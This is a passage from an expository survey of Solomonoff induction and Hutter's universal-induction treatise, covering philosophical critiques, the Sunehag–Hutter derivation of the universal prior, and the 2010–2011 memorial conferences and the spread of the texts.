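*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports this with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times more likely in the world with the white raven, so if both worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

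The defense is less convincing for M than for Good's example. When a deterministic computable rule produces the observations, M violates the criterion infinitely often, but Solomonoff's rescaled version does so only finitely many times. This suggests most of the violations come from the probability that M loses at each step. The theorem also concerns only whether belief rises or falls, so it does not answer the treatise's question about amounts.

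The treatise makes a stronger claim about old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. Bayesians have trouble deciding what prior to give a theory proposed after the data are known, and whether the data can then support it. The universal prior of a theory H is 2^(-K(H)), regardless of when someone thinks of it. A theory that merely copies 1,000 patternless bits of data takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so its prior is no higher than the probability of getting the data from coin flips.

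Rathmanner and Hutter consider the problem of induction "formally solved". In practice, scientists can't be sure they have found a theory's shortest formulation. The shortest one they know gives a minimum for the theory's prior probability, but finding a shorter one could raise that minimum.

### Which universal machine?

These weights all depend on the universal machine U. A contrived machine can make any string look simple and can predict any continuation of a short sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using only "natural" machines, for which a short interpreter exists on some agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they admit that picking the most natural one would be circular.

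Hutter's remedy is to put existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that M never has to predict from a short sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter add that predictions become independent of U as the sequence grows. This is true with probability one if the data come from a computable distribution, because every universal machine's predictions then converge to the correct values. But Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions fail to converge.

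The remedy also assumes a sensible choice of universal machine U. All of scientific knowledge is still a finite string, so for any prediction, some universal machine yields it given that string. Hutter claims only that the predictions become less sensitive to "reasonable" choices of U.

Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that Solomonoff long searched for an objective machine before accepting the choice of machine as subjective prior information. Hutter (2007) mentions Markus Müller's attempt to make M unique. By 2010 Müller had concluded that there was no way to completely remove the dependence on the machine.

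Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defenses of the theory conflict. When critics call the choice of U arbitrary, defenders answer that different priors converge as data accumulate. When critics object that M is incomputable, defenders point to computable approximations. But computable approximations do not always converge, so people who use them cannot rely on convergence to make the choice of U harmless.

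A bad choice of prior can do permanent damage to AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed machines that give a high prior to a world in which any departure from a fixed course of action ends all future reward. As long as AIXI expects some reward from that course, it never deviates, so it never discovers that deviating is harmless. A pure predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

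### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument that he finds in many writings on the theory. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favor continuations that make the data more compressible, and that they converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg objects that simplicity plays no part in the proof. M is equivalent to a weighted average of all lower semicomputable sources, and any Bayesian average converges to the truth if the true source is among its hypotheses. As with the weighted vote, the limit on its total error depends only on the weight of the true source, whether that source is simple or complex. The argument then shows only that a predictor that assumes a lower semicomputable source succeeds when there is one, and Sterkenburg does not consider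 this a justification for Occam's razor.

One possible reply is that the treatise derives the preference for simplicity from indifference. If all 30-bit programs are equally likely, and a shorter program still works when arbitrary bits follow it, then a 10-bit program has 2^20 versions, over a million, while a 29-bit program has two. Rathmanner and Hutter call this result a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. But Sterkenburg's result on biased coins shows that the theory can succeed without treating programs equally.

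Simplicity does affect speed, since the limit on M's errors is lower for simpler sources. This helps if the world is simple by U's standards. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that structure is everywhere and point to the success of fractal compression on images of natural scenery. But this evidence comes from past experience, so it cannot answer Hume's objection.

They address Hume more directly with a limit on future errors. After the data x of length n, the expected total of future errors is at most

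(K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + O(1)

K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the true source μ when the program can use x as input. Suppose the source repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The original limit allows about a million errors. After one copy of the image, however, the program needs only an instruction to repeat it, so the new limit is small. If the future differs greatly from the past, K(μ|x) is large and the limit is weak. The formula therefore doesn't assume that nature is uniform. But someone still trying to learn μ can't tell whether K(μ|x) is small.

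### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. The urn with equally likely sequences is an example, since even drawing 999 black balls gives no information about the next ball. Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the assumption of equal likelihood as absurd for the real world. In his 2007 paper, Hutter explains how M avoids this assumption. The random bits are still uniform, but the universal machine that reads them is more likely to produce structured output.

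In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter extended this answer to classification, arguing that a single universal bias toward compressible problems is enough for every interesting domain. Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald gave a different answer in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). They pointed out that the theorems treat an algorithm as working from data alone, while many standard algorithms also require the user to supply a model of the problem. They argued that such an algorithm can be justified relative to this model, whose bias comes from knowledge of the particular problem rather than from Lattimore and Hutter's universal preference for simplicity.

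Sterkenburg argues in the 2026 chapter that every computable method needs a restrictive bias. For any computable method, the construction Leike and Hutter use to prove that M is incomputable yields a computable sequence on which the method never succeeds. M avoids this problem only because it is incomputable.

### A computable world and an incomputable predictor

The convergence theorem assumes the data come from a computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter find this reasonable because scientific models consist of precise rules that a computer can follow, with random bits added for quantum mechanics. Sterkenburg replies that the original Church–Turing thesis concerns what people can calculate. Whether nature is computable is a separate question, which he considers hard to evaluate.

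Hutter's better reply is that M can succeed without this assumption. Suppose a coin lands heads with an incomputable probability. Laplace's rule is computable and learns that probability from the tosses. M dominates Laplace's predictor ξ, so M's total expected logarithmic error exceeds that of ξ by at most K(ξ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(ξ) is the complexity of ξ. The same holds for any other computable predictor, so M does almost as well as the best of them in any world.

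Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, which holds that induction will succeed if any method can. He accepts the mathematics but doubts that M counts as a method. To make a prediction, someone has to stop approximating M. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule does, M is not within practical reach. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal.

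Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that incomputability is the theory's biggest drawback and that existing approximations are infeasible, crude or limited. They still regard M as a gold standard and compare it with perfect chess. No computer can search every possible game, but Deep Blue approximated such a search well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Sterkenburg objects that the standard is too loose to guide anyone, because every computable method is an approximation of M for some choice of U and some limit on computing time. He applies this objection to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten, and who saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but argues that it identifies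 a bias toward a particular kind of simplicity, and that researchers still have to work out which data this bias suits.

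## The 2011 Solomonoff memorial and the spread of the texts

Solomonoff died on December 7, 2009, and his colleagues honored him at two conferences. Hutter chaired the first, in Lugano in March 2010. He had a smaller part in the second, held in Melbourne in late 2011, which produced a memorial volume.

### Lugano and Melbourne

The Lugano meeting, AGI-10, was part of a series on artificial general intelligence, AI that is not limited to one specialized task. Solomonoff had planned to give an invited lecture there, and the AGI Conference's *Committees* page still lists him on the program committee, with Hutter as conference chair. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber announced in a eulogy, *Ray Solomonoff*, that the meeting would go ahead "In Memoriam Ray Solomonoff". According to the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release*, Hutter gave an hour-long tutorial on universal artificial intelligence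 on March 5. Two days later he read out Solomonoff's last paper, "Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI", finished shortly before Solomonoff's death.

The Solomonoff 85th Memorial Conference ran from November 30 to December 2, 2011, at Monash University in Melbourne. David Dowe of Monash chaired the conference and its program. The call for papers, *Solomonoff 85th memorial conf', Nov/Dec 2011, 1st Call for Papers*, lists Hutter as one of fifteen members of the program committee, along with Chaitin, Levin, Gács and Vitányi. Monash University's *Pioneer of machine learning celebrated* reports that researchers came from more than 15 countries. Levin, the computer scientist Ming Li and Solomonoff's widow, Grace, were among the keynote speakers.

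Dowe welcomed any work that compared with Solomonoff's or built on it, including minimum message length, which Wallace and Boulton introduced in 1968. This method rests on similar principles but selects the single best model of the data, while Solomonoff's averages over all models. Dowe edited the proceedings, *Algorithmic Probability and Friends. Bayesian Prediction and Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which Springer published as volume 7070 of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science. Hutter co-wrote three of the 35 chapters. The two discussed earlier are the paper on when different definitions of the universal prior coincide and the reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. The third, with Peter Sunehag, derives Solomonoff induction in a new way.

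Hutter also publicized the conference in a mailing-list message. Under the heading "Ray Solomonoff and his legacy", he listed it with obituaries by Vitányi and Grace Solomonoff, Solomonoff's website and the treatise, which he described as dedicated to Solomonoff. He probably sent the message in the first half of June 2011, since the treatise came out on June 3 and he gave June 16 as the deadline for papers. He called induction a "(supposedly open)" philosophical problem, which fits the treatise's claim to have solved it. The memorial website, *Ray Solomonoff*, links to "Marcus Hutter's Legacy Page" directly below Vitányi's obituary.

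### Four demands on a predictor

Hutter's encyclopedia articles define M and then show how well it predicts. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, instead ask how a predictor should behave and derive the formula from the answer. They do not assume that the predictor holds probabilities or updates them by Bayes' rule.

In their setting, a hidden program on a fixed universal machine produces a binary sequence, which an agent sees one bit at a time. The agent must answer with its own program, and its reward depends on both programs. If the reward depends only on the next few bits, the answer serves as a prediction. If the reward depends on exactly which program the agent names, the task is closer to choosing a scientific hypothesis.

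| Principle | Demand on the agent | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Answer with a program that prints the predicted bits | Programs as the possibilities to consider | The task is no longer defined, since this demand is part of it |
| Rationality | Choose consistently when the rewards change | Probabilities, and choice by expected reward | The agent could always give the same short program |
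| Indifference | Let the first choice depend only on program length and rewards | The prior | Any prior would do |
| Time consistency | Keep an answer that the new data fit, if the rewards still concern the same bits | Updating by conditional probability | The agent could change its mind about what it originally believed |

Most of the mathematics uses the rationality principle. Sunehag and Hutter treat a choice as a bet, which is a list of rewards, one for each program that might be the hidden one. The agent can accept a bet, reject it or be neutral, subject to three axioms. If it is willing to take a bet, it must be willing to refuse the reverse bet. If it finds two bets acceptable, it must also accept any combination of them in positive amounts. It must be willing to take any bet that cannot lose, and it must take any bet that is certain to win.

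These axioms do not mention probability, yet they imply that the agent acts as if it had probabilities. For every such agent there are weights p1, p2, p3 and so on, none of them negative, such that the agent takes a bet with rewards r1, r2, r3, … whenever

p1 × r1 + p2 × r2 + p3 × r3 + … > 0

and refuses it whenever the sum is negative. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are probabilities and the sum is an expected reward.

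With only two possible programs, A and B, the proof can be pictured on a plane. Each bet is a point whose coordinates are its rewards under A and under B. The axioms imply that the acceptable bets fill one side of a straight line through the origin, and the line's slope gives the agent's odds. For example, an agent that will risk up to $3 to win $1 if A is the hidden program acts as if A had a probability of 3/4. For infinitely many programs, the proof replaces the line with the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating sets.

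In the infinite case, the rewards must also shrink toward zero further down the list of programs. Otherwise the axioms would allow beliefs that give every program a probability of zero but the whole list a probability of one. Sunehag and Hutter can drop the condition if they add another axiom. The condition is harmless for predicting a fixed number of bits, because there are only finitely many possible outcomes.

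### Apples, oranges and carrots

A rational agent must have a prior, but it can be almost any prior. The indifference principle is meant to select one. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes takes any bet on them whose two rewards add up to more than zero, so it gives them equal probability. But with more than two outcomes, the probabilities depend on how the agent divides them up.

Sunehag and Hutter imagine a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code can describe the contents. Its first digit is 0 for a vegetable and 1 for a fruit, and a second digit distinguishes apples from oranges. A carrot needs no second digit, since it is the only vegetable. If an agent is indifferent about each digit, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange get 1/4 each. Another code gives each item its own letter from a three-letter alphabet. Indifference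 now gives each item 1/3, so the probability of a fruit rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The two agents would act differently. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the box contains a fruit and costs $1.50 if it contains the carrot. The agent using the binary code expects to lose 25 cents and refuses, while the agent using the three-letter code expects to gain about 17 cents and accepts. A code that first separated citrus fruit from everything else would give the orange a probability of 1/2. Indifference therefore produces a prior only after someone has chosen a representation, and that choice determines which distinctions count as basic. The urn in the treatise raises the same problem.

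For sequences, Sunehag and Hutter use the universal machine as the code. Every program that prints a string x, possibly followed by more symbols, is a code word for x. They treat 0 and 1 as equally likely for each bit, so a program of n bits has weight 2^(-n), and M(x) is the sum of the weights of all the code words for x.

Because of dominance, these weights are always at least a fixed fraction of those that any other computable code would give. This limits how much the universal code can underweight anything, but the derivation, like the theory, still depends on the choice of the machine U.

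The short statement of the principle is also weaker than the derivation requires. If only length and rewards matter, programs of equal length are treated alike, but this doesn't determine how much less a longer program should count. A weight of 3^(-n) for a program of length n would also satisfy the principle. The factor of 2 comes from applying indifference to each bit separately. Sunehag and Hutter add in a side remark that using only the shortest program for each string would change the weights by at most a constant factor. The coding theorem guarantees this for finished strings, but Gács's counterexample rules it out for the beginnings of sequences that M describes.

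### Updating and acting

Time consistency determines how the agent responds to new data. Suppose it gives the two-bit continuations 00, 01, 10 and 11 the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and then sees a 0, which rules out 10 and 11. If the agent had predicted 00 and now switched to 01, it would be abandoning a prediction whose first bit had just proved correct, with nothing in the data to favor the change. To exclude such switches for every possible reward, the agent has to keep the ratio between the probabilities of 00 and 01 at two to one. Their new probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, the same as their conditional probabilities given the 0.

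To reach AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace the hidden sequence with a hidden environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations. The agent now chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations. The same axioms lead it to weight the possible environments and pick the policy with the highest expected reward. The requirement that rewards shrink is harder to defend here, because it means less is at stake in environments further down the list. Sunehag and Hutter call this requirement somewhat restrictive.

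The derivation gives a reason to use M that doesn't depend on how well it predicts. But an agent can be perfectly consistent and still predict badly, so the case for M's accuracy still rests on Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Sunehag and Hutter also define the task to include a computable source.

### How readers found Hutter's texts

The only substantial readership count is for the Scholarpedia article on algorithmic probability by Hutter and colleagues. A copy printed on August 27, 2015, shows 58,530 visits, or about 20 a day since Scholarpedia accepted the article in August 2007. The counter shows how often people opened the page, not how many read it, and some visitors surely came back.

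Hutter also directed readers to the subject through his website, where his page on algorithmic information theory links to tutorials, courses, papers and the Scholarpedia guide. The page recommends seven books, only one of them his own. It also links to his mailing list, which was over 20 years old when he moved it to Google Groups in April 2019. Hutter wrote that he had moderated the list for 17 years and wanted someone to take over before it died from his lack of attention.

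It continued to host technical discussion. In a 2022 thread, *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Hutter answered questions about how the error bounds change with different loss measures, and pointed to papers and an experimental comparison. But the audience was small. The archive recorded 32 views of Hutter (2025), *AIT&ML Community Hub (live now) -and- Online&InPerson Symposium soon (30-31 July)*, which announced a new website and a free symposium in London.

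Students can use the slides from Hutter's course. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he places algorithmic probability fourth, after an overview and chapters on Kolmogorov complexity and Bayesian probability. His bibliography now links a set of slides to the 2024 textbook. It also links to an episode of the Cartesian Cafe podcast, which Hutter says on his home page covers "a tiny fraction" of the book.

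The 2025 website is a meeting place for researchers working on Solomonoff induction and AIXI. According to its launch announcement, *Launching new AIXI research community website reading group*, Hutter wanted more regular meetings between conferences, and senior researchers to advise the students he did not have time to advise himself. The mathematician Boumediene Hamzi planned a reading group on the textbook. The announcement also thanks Aram Ebtekar, who had taken part in the 2022 thread, so at least one person from the old mailing list helped with the new community. That November, *Informal Friday Seminar* (Meister, 2025) advertised a two-hour talk by Hutter on the theory in Sydney.

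### Documented reuse

Another author's explicit use of the texts is a better sign of influence than a visitor count. Xi Li's *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* (2012), a talk at Peking University, states on its first page that it draws on the treatise, and its abstract opens with the same sentence as the treatise. The talk adds a survey of philosophers from Bacon to Carnap, convergence proofs and an introduction to AIXI.

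Li also calculates how much support a black raven provides, a question that Rathmanner and Hutter had left open for their own system. He compares the hypothesis that all ravens are black with the hypothesis that half of them are. If a randomly chosen raven is black, the odds of the first hypothesis double, because the observation was certain under the first and had a probability of 1/2 under the second. If a randomly chosen non-black object is not a raven, the odds hardly change, because this was almost certain under both. These results match intuition for the two hypotheses, but the calculation uses ordinary Bayesian reasoning and doesn't show that M would produce the same results.

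Charles Alexandre Bédard acknowledges Hutter more modestly in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which he wrote for a graduate course in Switzerland in 2023. He names the textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi as his most notable source and says he also gained insights from Hutter, among others. The main text ends with the coding theorem and lower semicomputable semimeasures, just before the theory of prediction that Hutter emphasizes in his expositions. Hutter links to 30 hours of Bédard's recorded lectures.

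*Solomonoff Induction and a Definition of Intelligence*, an undated talk in a Cambridge series on safe AI, cited a 2007 work by Hutter for AIXI. The treatise also reached LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in June 2011. The post *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (Link)* consists of the abstract and links to the paper, which the poster had found through Shane Legg's blog. One commenter promised to try to read it. Three comments elsewhere on the forum, the last in January 2014, link to the post. These links show that people passed the treatise on, but give little indication of how many of them studied it.

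### Other guides to the theory

In February 2011, several months before the treatise appeared, a LessWrong post called *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* had already recommended another introduction, by Legg, who had written the Scholarpedia article with Hutter and Vitányi. The poster warned that an intuitive grasp was not enough and that details mattered, such as the difference between measures and semimeasures. Another post, *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, also quotes Legg. Someone who learned the theory on the forum may therefore never have read Hutter's own expositions.

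The case that the field learned from Li and Vitányi's textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, is even stronger. It is Bédard's main source. Hutter and colleagues refer readers to it for a general survey and for the exact definitions behind M, and Sunehag and Hutter also rely on it for definitions and proofs.

News of Solomonoff's work also spread through his obituaries. Vitányi's appeared in the journal *Algorithms* in 2010, and the Logic List's *Ray Solomonoff (1926-2009)* passed it on to logicians. Vitányi wrote that Solomonoff had "partially" resolved the problem of the prior, a more cautious verdict than Hutter's. A longer obituary by Gács and Vitányi reached information theorists through a society newsletter in 2011.

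Grace Solomonoff wrote the fullest account of Ray Solomonoff's life. She contributed a version to the 2013 volume and has kept expanding it. The latest version, in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026), is dated July 25, 2026, which would have been his hundredth birthday. She recalls that students at his lectures would fall asleep or leave by the side door, and that she didn't understand him at first either. As a poet, she came to see his many descriptions of the same data as a mathematical counterpart to metaphor.

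Some of her borrowing from Hutter is explicit. She quotes a 2011 letter in which he wrote that M "constitutes a universal solution of the induction problem", cites the treatise and reproduces a picture he made of the formula. She also explains the theory through Occam's razor, Epicurus and Bayes' rule, as Rathmanner and Hutter do. But for the first two she quotes Solomonoff's 1960 report, in which he already favored short descriptions and proposed giving some weight to every description of a sequence, so the resemblance may come from their common source.
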